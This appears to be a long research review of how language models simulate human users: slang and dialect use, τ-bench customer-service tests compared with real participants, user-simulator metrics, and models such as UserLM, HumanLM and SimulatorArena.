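Many new words are compounds, which join whole words ("backwash"), or blends, which join parts of words ("brunch"). When GPT-4o chose its own meanings, it made compounds and blends in roughly human proportions, with a slight bias towards compounds that grew when the researchers supplied the meanings. Llama made fewer of both. These proportions are rough because the software counted a word as a blend if its first part could begin a known word and its last part could end one, a test that even "swoopaloo", a dance move,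 passed.

GPT-4o's new words also had more parts, averaging 2.44 when the researchers supplied the meaning and 2.63 when the model chose it, compared with 2.03 for people and 1.70 for Llama. The software counted five parts in "sploodlekabob", meaning a delightful combination of foods.

The topics also differed, with sex and swearing prominent in the human definitions and energy, excitement and laughter prominent in GPT-4o's. Wu and Sun suspect this is because models are trained to avoid offensive content, which would fit the overly positive group chats that Bian and colleagues found. A slang dictionary probably contains a larger share of rude words than everyday conversation does, so the difference in actual conversation may be smaller.

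Finally, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on sets of 1,000 entries. The words Llama invented averaged about 2.0 parts after training on GPT-4o's new words, compared with 1.8 after training on human ones. Neither source made Llama much better at picking the right term or definition from four options. When Llama wrote definitions, their similarity to the dictionary's rose from 0.47 to 0.50 with human entries and to 0.49 with GPT-4o's. The human entries were therefore only slightly better training data for these tasks. But a simulated user trained on generated slang would probably reproduce the patterns of the model that generated it.

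No one appears to have repeated the comparison with newer models.

### Inventing a word and using one with a friend

This study doesn't show that simulated conversations are full of words like "zorkmingle". A dictionary lists each term once, however common it is, and leaves out who said it to whom. Friends rarely invent words for each other and mostly use ones they both know, so a simulated friend hardly needs the ability to invent slang, which Wu and Sun tested.

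Models also seem to invent few words unless something prompts them to. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) recreated 25 situations in which a real Korean word had emerged. Four copies of a model played members of the community over twelve episodes, without instructions to coin anything. The researchers then asked each copy separately whether a name had emerged, and counted a name if at least two copies gave the same one. In trials with three models, only 8% to 24% of sessions produced such a name. Adding personas and the community's habits of speech raised the figure to between 38% and 84%, and a reminder of how Korean forms words raised it to about 90%. The language and most of the models differ from those in Wu and Sun's study, but the result suggests that the models in that study coined many words in large part because they were asked to.

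Studies of dialect come closer to ordinary conversation. A dialect has its own grammar and lasts much longer than slang, but it can also show that a speaker belongs to a group. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) uses 100 excerpts from interviews in which speakers of African American English talked with someone they knew well. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini wrote the next turn, and the researchers looked for five grammatical features, such as the missing "is" in "she fun". At least one feature occurred in 14% of the real next turns, but in only 5.0% to 7.5% of the models' turns.

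The human figure comes from only 100 turns. The models also received a summary of what the speaker would say, apparently in standard English, which may have influenced their wording. But *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that models underused the dialect's grammar, and that their texts were more positive than human ones.

In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), however, raters judged that models' continuations of texts resembled African American English about as closely as human writing did, and sometimes more closely. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played teenagers in conversations about mental health. Reviewers rated it "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5, but these general ratings don't show whether a teenager would find the slang current.

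### Understanding a term and producing it

A model can recognise a way of speaking without using it. In De Timmerman and colleagues' study, Gemini detected the dialect's features best when it reasoned before answering, but it then used them least in its own turns.

How well models understand new words depends heavily on how a tester asks about them. Kim and colleagues collected 4,271 recent Korean words, including official terms as well as slang, and tested 21 models on them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the newer models. In each cell, the first figure is for words that appeared before the model's training data ended, and the second is for later words.

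| Model | Defined the word alone | Defined it after one example | Chose the right word for a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.5, 19.5 | 70.0, 41.5 | 97.8, 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.8, 11.2 | 62.2, 41.8 | 92.8, 86.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.9, 25.8 | 71.9, 51.8 | 98.3, 94.6 |

The multiple-choice task alone would make the problem seem nearly solved. Wu and Sun's figures need the same caution. GPT-4o picked the correct definition of a slang term 99% of the time, but the three wrong definitions came from randomly chosen entries. Colloquial words were the hardest in the Korean tests, and web search made them easier but did not eliminate the difficulty.

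Chinese internet slang is hard for models too. In *CNeo-Bench*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to define 4,759 terms, such as "886", which sounds like "bye-bye" when read aloud. The best, Kimi-K2.5, got 68% right and GPT-5.1 got 51%, though the researchers had switched off step-by-step reasoning. Some models could explain a term but gave a paraphrase when asked for the phrase behind it.

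These tests are harder than conversation in one way, because a real message usually provides some context. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) found that models defined queer slang better when it appeared in a sentence or the prompt identified it as slang, but they still did worse than people.

Even people can understand a new word without being able to use it well. In *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?*, Rudinger, Ki and colleagues (2026) had 234 non-native English speakers learn eight terms, including "delulu" and "crash out", and write messages to an imaginary American friend. Native speakers gave higher ratings to messages from learners who had read an AI-written explanation than to messages from learners who had no help. But the learners who read the explanation were no better at judging whether other people's messages used a term appropriately. Native speakers still wrote clearly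 better messages, and the learners tended to overrate their own. Testers could have native speakers rate a model's messages in the same way, which would reveal more about its use of slang than a multiple-choice question.

### When the simulated partner avoids slang

If a simulated user never uses slang, a test can't show whether the assistant understands it. Simulated users seem to write more formally than real ones. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) found that they used more polite and hedged language, while real users were more direct and emotional. A simulated customer who writes only standard English could also hide problems that dialect speakers would have with an assistant.

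Asking the simulator to be more casual would solve only part of this problem. A simulator can't use words newer than its training data unless someone supplies them. If the same model plays both the user and the assistant, the simulated user is unlikely to use a word the assistant can't interpret. The assistant could then score high because both roles lack the same vocabulary.

Reused words may cause more trouble than invented ones. An assistant that meets "zorkmingle" can tell that the word is unfamiliar and ask what it means. But if a teenager writes "I crashed out last night", meaning that she lost control of her emotions, an assistant that knows only the older meaning would think she had fallen asleep and would have no reason to ask. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026), a study of slang on Reddit, also identifies familiar words with new meanings as particularly difficult for models. If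 simulators tend to use invented words in conversation, as they did in Wu and Sun's dictionary, they would rarely test whether an assistant understands reused ones.

Misunderstanding slang would often not matter, since an assistant can refund a jacket without knowing why the customer called it "cheugy". Where it could matter, a tester can give the simulated user recent terms with real examples of their use, or take messages from real chats. Separately scoring whether the assistant understood those terms would show whether slang caused a failure.

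### When the model uses slang at the wrong moment

An assistant can also understand a slang term and still be the wrong speaker to use it. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), American middle-school pupils played a game in which they chatted with each other and with bots that impersonated them. The bots used GPT-4o-mini, an older model. One pupil was frightened when a bot started saying "no cap" (roughly, "no lie"), because the pupils had given it other slang but "never taught it" that phrase. Another pupil avoided slang after the bots began using it.

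The pupils were unsettled partly because the bot had apparently chosen a phrase that suited their age. Slang had also become less useful for showing who belonged to the group. On the second day, the share of messages in which pupils drew on things the bots couldn't know, such as the colour of the wall, rose from 3% to 15%. The pupils knew there were impostors in the chat, so they were probably more suspicious than they would be elsewhere.

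*Finding A Voice* (2025) tested chatbots that used African American English. According to De Timmerman and colleagues, speakers of the dialect rated text chatbots lower when the chatbots used more of its features. Developers therefore need different standards for simulated users and assistants. A simulated user should use slang and dialect about as often as the people it represents, but an assistant that did the same might annoy them.

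None of these studies measured how often models use slang at the wrong moment. A test with simulated users could detect the problem only if those users reacted to misplaced slang as real people do, and nobody appears to have checked whether they would.

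## Customer service: real people in place of simulated customers

In early 2026, two groups of researchers replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench, a well-known customer-service test, with people. They examined whether people write differently from simulated customers and whether the difference changes the score of an agent, a model that can look up and change records as well as talk. Each group had people talk to only one agent, so neither tested whether simulation changes which agent scores best.

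### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, one language model plays the customer and another is the agent under test. The agent has a written policy to follow and software tools for searching and editing the company's database. The simulated customer has private instructions and sees only the agent's messages.

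One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or only the exchanges, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. Her instructions also describe her as in debt, sad and "very brief". The agent passes if the only change in the database is the return of the bottle, refunded to her credit card, and the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

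The program checks nothing else. An agent could still pass if it was rude to Mei or broke the shop's policy by returning the bottle before she confirmed. Yao and colleagues accepted this because the check is quick and doesn't need a judge. The check works only if each task has a single correct outcome, so they ran the tasks many times and rewrote the instructions until they could find no ambiguity.

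Simulated customers also made it cheap to measure reliability, at about $0.61 a conversation. GPT-4o, the best agent in 2024, completed 61% of the shop tasks on average, but its chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts was below 25%.

Yao and colleagues knew that their simulated customers had weaknesses. One, who wanted a less bright lamp, approved the lamp the agent suggested without checking its features. They argued that real customers make mistakes too, and that agents should cope with them. But simulated customers prepare an agent for real ones only if they make similar mistakes.

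### 451 people play the customer

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, a team at Carnegie Mellon University, including some of SOTOPIA's authors, gave the simulated customers' instructions to 451 adults in the United States. The participants chatted with an agent based on GPT-5.2, then filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, so the researchers could compare people with other people as well as with models.

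Next, 31 models played the customer with the same agent and tasks. Most were general-purpose models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Four had extra training to imitate people, including UserLM-8B, a small model trained to write the user's side of a conversation. All 31 are older than the leading models of late 2026.

People often sent fragments, and 29.0% of their turns had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. They used a polite word such as "please" or "sorry" in 15.3% of turns, while GPT-4o did so in 49.0%.

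Simulated customers also gave more details up front, which can spare an agent from having to work out what is missing. UserLM-8B gave an average of 4.8 identifiers per turn, such as order numbers and email addresses, while people gave 2.6. On a set of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini used 43% of its words in its first two turns, while people used 32% of theirs.

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. Asked for a name and postcode, a person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, began "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson" and explained that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns and the person in eight. The researchers present this as an example of people giving information bit by bit, but some of the person's extra turns came from an authentication error. Both had given the same name and postcode, yet the agent found GPT-4o's order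 immediately, while the person had to try again.

The clearest contrast in reactions to errors comes from an airline task in which the agent brought up the wrong booking. The human customer replied "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised for not knowing the right booking number, then asked the agent to add three bags to a booking that the agent had just said was for a different trip. Overall, GPT-4o changed its approach or request in 19.1% of turns, compared with 8.4% for people, and simulated customers used less accusatory language than people did.

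GPT-4o did not always sound calm. When it had trouble exchanging a luggage set, it wrote that it might be "cursed with bad luck today". It expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its turns, twice as often as people did.

### Turning the differences into one number

To compare a simulator with people on one behaviour, the researchers used the Dice formula:

Dice = 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

M is the model's rate, H is the human rate and min(M, H) is the smaller of the two. Equal rates score 100. For short turns, GPT-4o scores 2 × 1.0 / (1.0 + 29.0) × 100, or about 6.7.

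| Share of turns | People | GPT-4o | Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 6.7 |
| Polite word | 15.3% | 49.0% | 47.6 |
| Change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61.1 |
| Uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 66.7 |

The formula depends on the ratio between the rates, so it can exaggerate differences in rare behaviours. On the set of 50 tasks, people asked a clarifying question in 0.8% of turns and GPT-5-mini never did, which gives a score of 0, the worst possible result.

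The User-Sim Index is the average of six scores, each out of 100. Four are averages of Dice scores for groups of related behaviours. The fifth measures how closely the model's survey answers match people's. The sixth is based on calibration error. To calculate this error, the researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, measured the gap at each level between the agent's success rate with the simulator and with people, and averaged the gaps. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model from China, had a calibration error of 11.9 percentage points, which gives a score of 88.1.

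| Component | People compared with other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
| Survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
| Agent's success (100 minus calibration error) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
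| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek's six scores average 76.0, the highest index of any simulator. Newer models were not reliably better. OpenAI's models improved from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 to 73.5 for GPT-5.1, but Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro only 61.7.

The index is a poor guide to which simulator gives the most accurate scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the lowest indexes, 60.3, mostly because it didn't write or react like a person. But its calibration error was 8.1 points, lower than DeepSeek's and the same as the error between groups of people. Calibration error is one component of the index, and it is more useful than the overall index for choosing a simulator only to estimate how often an agent will succeed.

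The index can also miss serious faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* planted ten faults in simulated users, such as approving broken work or pursuing the wrong goal, and the behavioural part of the index detected none of them. Those simulated users were asking for apps and documents, so the index might do better in customer service, which it was designed for.

### Scores, ratings and the automatic check

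The GPT-5.2 agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It completed more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%, and fewer with all four specially trained simulators. The researchers attribute the lower rates to those simulators' difficulty following complicated instructions.

The researchers conclude that cooperative simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. This is plausible, but they didn't vary politeness and the amount of detail separately, so it's unclear which, if either, raised the success rate.

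Simulators also overrated the experience. When GPT-5.1 filled in the survey for the same conversations, it rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by 55% of the scale's range, and its overall ratings were higher by 18% of the range. It judged task completion slightly more strictly than people did.

People's judgments were largely unrelated to the results of τ-bench's automatic check. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Their ratings of efficiency and other qualities were also nearly the same whether the agent passed or failed.

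The check can still be right when people disagree with it, because a customer can't see the database. If the agent orders the wrong lamp and confirms the exchange, a participant may report success, while a real customer would discover the mistake when the parcel arrived. But people can notice problems that the check ignores, such as an agent that needs far too many steps. A company would want to know both whether the records are right and whether customers are satisfied.

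The researchers also tried to make a simulator more realistic with a persona prompt. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. On the set of 50 tasks, the simulator's index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

Some behaviours improved. Polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, though this was still above people's rate of 11% on these tasks. But uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's rate of 6%, and emotional language became rarer despite the request for frustration. The models that Kamoi and colleagues instructed to misunderstand and digress overshot in a similar way. The persona test used only one model and one prompt, so a better prompt might still work.

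### Four countries and six levels of difficulty

*Lost in Simulation*, by researchers at the University of California, Irvine, and the AI company Cohere, used GPT-4o as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded on 75.9% of the 115 shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer and 67.0% with another simulated customer, a gap of nearly 9 points. The researchers couldn't tell whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more capable or had seen τ-bench's tasks during training.

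For the comparison with people, the researchers recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 shop tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, based on how many times the agent had succeeded in five runs with GPT-4o as the customer. Each participant did four tasks.

The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants, compared with 50% with the simulated customer. Tasks were grouped into six levels by how many times the agent had succeeded in five runs with the simulated customer. The gap was larger at some levels, and its direction varied. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulated customer, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five simulated runs. The calibration error averaged 15.1 points over the six levels.

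The method may have produced part of this pattern. When an agent has failed all five simulated runs, its success rate with people can only be the same or higher. The agent will also have failed some of those tasks through bad luck, and would do better on them in another five runs whoever played the customer. For the same reasons, success rates on the easiest tasks would tend to fall. The drop from 60% to 39.0% is harder to explain this way because those tasks were near the middle, but there were only three of them.

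A later experiment has the same problem. The researchers told the simulated customer to limit its polite words and reran the 18 tasks, and 11 moved to a different level, which they took as evidence that the wording of the prompt matters. But even with an unchanged prompt, a task with a true success rate of 60% has only about a one-in-three chance of scoring exactly three out of five.

### Whom the simulated customer represents worst

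The researchers also compared speakers of Standard American English with speakers of African American English. The table shows the agent's success rate with each group and the calibration error when the simulated customer stood in for that group.

| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
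| Standard American English, 18 to 34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| African American English, 18 to 34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated customer was the worst match for speakers of African American English and for Indian participants. The Indian participants' overall success rate was close to the simulated 50%, but that average hid larger errors that partly cancelled out. A company that checked only the average would have thought the simulation fairly accurate for its Indian customers.

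Chance probably contributed to these errors. In the Carnegie Mellon study, two groups of people could differ by 8.1 points on a similar measure, and each group had about as many conversations as each of the younger groups here. The gap between India and Kenya could therefore easily be noise.

The difference between the two American dialect groups is better supported. Each group had at least 100 people, and the gap in success rates remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, with success rates of 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 African American English speakers were in that age group.

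It is less clear that dialect caused the difference. Participants reported their own dialect, and the researchers kept only White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American English, so race and dialect always went together. The two groups wrote turns of almost the same length and used polite words about equally often. The researchers didn't report how often features of African American English occurred in the messages. However, the agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, in 39.0% of tasks with speakers of African American English, compared with 25.2% with speakers of Standard American English. Reading those conversations closely might show whether the agent had misread the dialect.

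Whatever the cause, a test with this simulated customer would not have revealed that the agent served one group worse. Giving the simulator a name and home city to match the participants didn't reliably help. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants when the simulator had an Indian name and a home in Mumbai, but rose by 8.6 points for Kenyans when it had Kenyan names and a home in Nairobi. The conversations contained no obvious differences in language or cultural references.

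### Do the two studies agree?

The studies mostly agree on behaviour. In *Lost in Simulation*, simulated customers used polite words in 39.2% of turns and people in 19.9%. The simulated customers' turns averaged 13.4 words, within the range of 11 to 15 for the various groups of people. This is compatible with the Carnegie Mellon finding on short turns, because a person who writes "80273" and then a long complaint can have the same average as a model that always writes one medium-length sentence.

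The success rates with people, 63.6% and 45.2%, are hard to compare because they come from different agents and tasks. GPT-5.2 is much newer than GPT-4o, and *Lost in Simulation* was designed to include as many tasks from the hardest levels as from the easiest.

The calibration errors are harder to reconcile. GPT-4o played the customer in both studies, but its error was 9.6 points at Carnegie Mellon and 15.1 with the American participants in *Lost in Simulation*. One likely reason is how the studies sorted tasks by difficulty. The Carnegie Mellon team used the agent's average success with all 31 simulators, which depends much less on luck than five runs with one simulator. The team also used all 165 tasks.

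The studies suggest that agents usually look somewhat better with simulated customers than with real people. The errors probably run in both directions, since the Indian average would otherwise be further from 50%, but the size of the error on the hardest tasks is uncertain.

In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) reused 483 of the Carnegie Mellon team's human conversations, in which the agent had succeeded 61% of the time, and ran the same agent with newer simulators. The success rate differed from the rate with human customers by 9 points when GPT 5.4 Mini played the customer and by 21 points when Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did. The researchers don't say whether the simulated rates were higher or lower.

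They also found that a more human-like customer could give a less accurate score. One method of writing personas made GPT 5.4 Mini much harder to tell apart from people, but raised the error in the success rate from 9 points to 22. Their own method, which learns a representation of how each user behaves, reduced Gemini's error from 21 points to 12 but didn't improve on GPT 5.4 Mini's 9. These are smaller, cheaper models, and nobody appears to have published the same comparison with the leading models of late 2026 as customers.

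### Playing a customer is not being one

The participants in these studies all played assigned customers and had nothing of their own at stake, which probably made them more patient than real customers. They also had to read a page of text to learn what their customers wanted. In one task from *Lost in Simulation*, the customer is supposed to ask about splitting a payment, and the instructions then list three fallback plans in order. A real customer would know what she wanted, but a participant could easily skip a step and fail the task.

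The people playing customers often seem to have caused the agent's failures. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with the simulator. They attribute these mistakes to the ambiguity and misunderstanding that people naturally bring to a conversation. Some surely do come from that, but others may be role-play errors, which would make the agent appear less successful with people than it would be in a real shop.

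To remove careless role-play, the Carnegie Mellon team had GPT-5 grade each conversation and survey, and kept only those that passed. In a trial on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 15, six of which a researcher would have kept. The filter may have removed some people who were merely terse or erratic, as real customers can be, making the remaining people look more like the simulators.

Real chats avoid the problem of role-play. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, used conversations between a telecoms company's customers and its support staff. A classifier could tell whole conversations written by GPT-4o-mini from the real ones every time, and single customer messages 93% of the time. They didn't measure how this difference affects an agent's score.

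The word counts are also rough. The Carnegie Mellon researchers counted "sorry" as polite, which would include "No, sorry, that's the wrong reservation". They counted "instead" as a sign that the customer was changing approach, so a person whose opening request was for the same luggage set "in red instead" probably added to that total. The counts of reactions to errors cover every turn, whether or not the agent had just made an error. The finding that simulators write more formally is better supported, because a separate trained classifier labelled 70% of a simulator's turns as formal and 52% of people's.

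Some of τ-bench's tasks are faulty too. In 2024, Yao and colleagues traced 4 of GPT-4o's 40 failures to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions. They corrected those, but later audits found more problems with the tasks and the automatic check. The faults were the same for people and simulators, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than either success rate alone. Ambiguous instructions could still distort the comparison if they confuse people more than they confuse models.

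### Would the same agent still win?

Neither study can settle this, because neither had people talk to more than one agent. The Carnegie Mellon team repeated part of the work with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, but only with simulated customers, to test whether the simulators would keep their order on the User-Sim Index. The simulators mostly did, but this isn't evidence about the order of the agents.

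The ranking could change if simulated customers help some agents more than others. For example, a customer who volunteers missing details helps an agent that is bad at asking for them much more than one that asks good questions.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* compared rankings for other kinds of work. It took nine agents that made things such as apps and games and ranked them by how satisfied real users seemed from their messages, then ranked them again with simulated users. The best simulator, taken from *SimulatorArena*, put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as the ranking from real users (a rank correlation of 0.67). On a measure that also considers the size of the gaps between agents, it scored 57 out of 100. The simulator from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, scored 33, though it was used outside customer service.

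*EIBench* (2026), a test of how well models manage people's emotions, reports rank correlations with human judges of 0.82 for one simulator and 0.70 for another. Each simulator scored the model it runs on higher than the other simulator did, so a company that uses one model as both agent and customer could get inflated scores for its product.

The Carnegie Mellon researchers recommend first comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. As of October 2026, Kantharuban and Mueller still listed this as untested for their simulators, and no one appears to have published such a check for τ-bench.

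## Simulated speakers trained on and checked against real people

Developers can answer the critics by making simulated users more like people, or by showing that a simulation is useful even where it isn't realistic. Researchers have tried both since 2024, and several have checked their results with people.

### Writing a person's next message

One way to test realism is to stop a real chat and have a model write what the person says next. *Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) does this with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots, mostly GPT-3.5. The study tests only whether the real and simulated transcripts differ.

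The researchers gave nine open models, all from 2024 or earlier, a person's first message and the chatbot's reply. The models had to write the person's next message or indicate that the person would have left. The researchers tried 46 prompts on 2,000 English conversations, which produced 828,000 simulated replies.

They compared the simulated messages with the real ones on 21 measures of vocabulary, grammar, meaning and style, such as length, parts of speech, topic and politeness. For most measures, the score was the correlation between the simulated and real values, which ignores consistent differences. If three people wrote 5, 10 and 20 words and a model wrote 15, 30 and 60, the model would get a perfect score for length.

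Even so, the correlations were low for all nine models, especially for grammar. The task was also hard for people. Twelve annotators who had not taken part in the original chats did better than the models only on grammar. Much of the difficulty seems to be that nobody can reliably guess what a stranger will type next.

The annotators were clearly better than the models at recognising when a chat was over. The models continued the conversation between 87.1% and 98.6% of the time, and did worse than a coin toss at predicting endings. This could matter in a test of an assistant, because a real user who gets a useless answer may just close the window, while a simulated user who always replies gives the assistant another chance.

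The simulations were most accurate for people who, like models, wrote politely, at length and with few typos. In the version published in July 2026, Ivey and colleagues conclude that models simulate only a narrow range of human dialogue. Tests with simulated users are therefore most likely to miss people who write tersely, rudely or carelessly.

### A model trained to write the user's side

Most simulated users are AI assistants playing the role of a user. Developers train assistants to be thorough, clear and helpful, which many users are not. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model, UserLM, to write the user's messages.

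The researchers also used WildChat to train UserLM. GPT-4o read each conversation and summarised what the user wanted. Given this summary and the conversation up to some point, UserLM learned to predict the user's next message. It also learned to produce a marker that ends the conversation after the assistant's last reply. A tester needs the summary to steer the simulated user towards a task, but the researchers deliberately left out the details because a simulated user with a detailed summary just repeats it.

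The researchers started from a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant. This worked better than retraining an assistant. They then measured perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about real text. A perplexity of 7 is roughly the uncertainty of having seven equally likely next words or pieces of words. On a separate collection of 8,011 chats, UserLM-8B had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 36.3 for an assistant built from the same base model.

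Six more tests compared simulators on particular behaviours. All scores in the table are out of 100, and higher is better except in the second row.

| Test | GPT-4o as the user | UserLM-8B | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Words copied from the summary | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Ending the chat when the real user did | 1.4 | 63.5 | not applicable |
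| Rated as human-written by an AI-text detector | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Staying in the user's role | 38.9 | 94.0 | not reported |
| Keeping to the original request | 71.0 | 94.7 | not reported |

In the role test, the simulated user asked a quiz question, and the assistant said it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, usually answered, as an assistant would. In the last test, when the user asked who sang a certain song, for example, the assistant suggested exploring unusual instruments instead. GPT-4o accepted such suggestions more often than UserLM did. The researchers assumed that real users would refuse, but they had no human data for either test. Some people would surely accept the suggestion.

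Stronger assistants did not always simulate users better. The smaller GPT-4o-mini stayed in the user's role 80% of the time, twice as often as GPT-4o.

Naous and colleagues then tested whether the choice of simulator changes an assistant's score. GPT-4o acted as the assistant and helped simulated users with 65 maths and programming tasks. It scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. The researchers consider the lower score more realistic, but they didn't have people attempt the same tasks.

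The drop could have other causes. UserLM-8B revealed about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for the GPT-4o simulator, so the assistant sometimes had less to work with. It also added extra demands much more often, such as forbidding the use of Python's built-in "min" and "max" functions. Real users do both of these things, but nobody measured whether they do them as often. In the customer-service study at Carnegie Mellon, the agent succeeded more often with people than with UserLM-8B, but less often than with most general-purpose simulators. If the same is true of maths and programming, GPT-4o's success rate with real users would be between its rates with the two simulators.

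### Modelling the person before the words

People can express the same opinion in very different words. One might call a policy a "bad idea", while another sarcastically writes "well, what a promising start". A model that learns to copy wording may pick up someone's fondness for emojis but get their opinion wrong. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model to work out a person's state of mind before writing their reply.

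HumanLM describes six aspects of this state: the person's beliefs, wants, values, feelings, position and way of communicating, such as asking questions or making claims. During training, the model wrote several descriptions of one aspect at a time, and a model judge scored them against what the person had actually written.

Scoring each respect separately makes it clearer what the model got wrong. Suppose a real comment on a wildfire expresses sympathy for the victims and anger at the government. A reply with only the sympathy and one with only the anger might get the same overall score, which wouldn't show what either was missing. HumanLM was also trained on scores for complete replies. Before writing one, it reasons about the person's state and decides what to emphasise.

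The researchers tested HumanLM on material from 26,000 people, including news comments, book reviews, emails and chats with assistants. A different model judge scored how well each simulated response matched the real one. HumanLM's scores were very low, averaging 13.2 out of 100, though they were on average 16% higher than those of the best alternatives. On the chats with assistants, the material closest to a test with simulated users, HumanLM scored 6.1 and UserLM scored 2.5. UserLM was meant to behave like users in general, not to predict what one person would say, so its low score doesn't make it useless.

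People gave HumanLM much higher marks. In a live study, 111 participants wrote a response to a Reddit post, then read three simulated versions based on their answers to a few questions about themselves. On average, they rated HumanLM's version 6.5 out of 10 for similarity to their own. It was the most similar of the three 41.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% for the version by Qwen3-8B, the small open model from which the researchers built HumanLM.

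The two models differed less in how human they sounded. About 77% of participants found HumanLM's response at least "quite natural", compared with 72% for Qwen3-8B. The training apparently did more to help the model say what a particular person would say than to help it sound human. Wu and colleagues did not use HumanLM to test an assistant, so their results are about transcripts rather than assistants' scores or rankings.

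### Do simulated users rate assistants as people do?

*SimulatorArena* directly compares scores from simulated conversations with scores from real ones. Its researchers paid 107 people to chat with nine assistants, all from 2024 or earlier, about a maths problem or a document they had chosen, and to rate the assistant out of 10. GPT-4o played the user in matching conversations with the same assistants and also served as the model judge that rated them.

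The basic simulated user reasoned before each message but had little information about the person it replaced. In another version, the researchers added a profile drawn from that person's real chat. The profile could cover what the person knew or wanted, how they wrote, and how they interacted, such as how often they asked for clarification.

| User | Words per message, tutoring | Words per message, documents | Correlation with human ratings, tutoring | Correlation with human ratings, documents |
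|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic simulated user | 89.5 | 123.9 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simulated user with the best profile | 23.5 | 58.2 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| People | 15.5 | 32.6 | – | – |

The profiles made the messages shorter and the ratings more accurate. In tutoring, a profile of how the person interacted worked best, while document writing needed the full profile. Information about writing style alone, such as grammar and punctuation, had little effect. This suggests that whether a simulated student makes typos matters little in a test of tutoring, and that whether it ever says "I don't get it" may matter more.

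Some of the remaining error came from the judge. When GPT-4o rated the real conversations, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for document writing. When the person in the conversation was also simulated, the correlations fell to 0.77 and 0.70, so simulation reduced accuracy a little in tutoring and more in document writing.

The correlations only partly test whether simulation picks the best assistant. The researchers calculated them over 27 averages, one for each assistant at each of three levels of difficulty or for each of three types of document. In tutoring, a simulator could raise its correlation somewhat just by giving lower ratings on harder problems.

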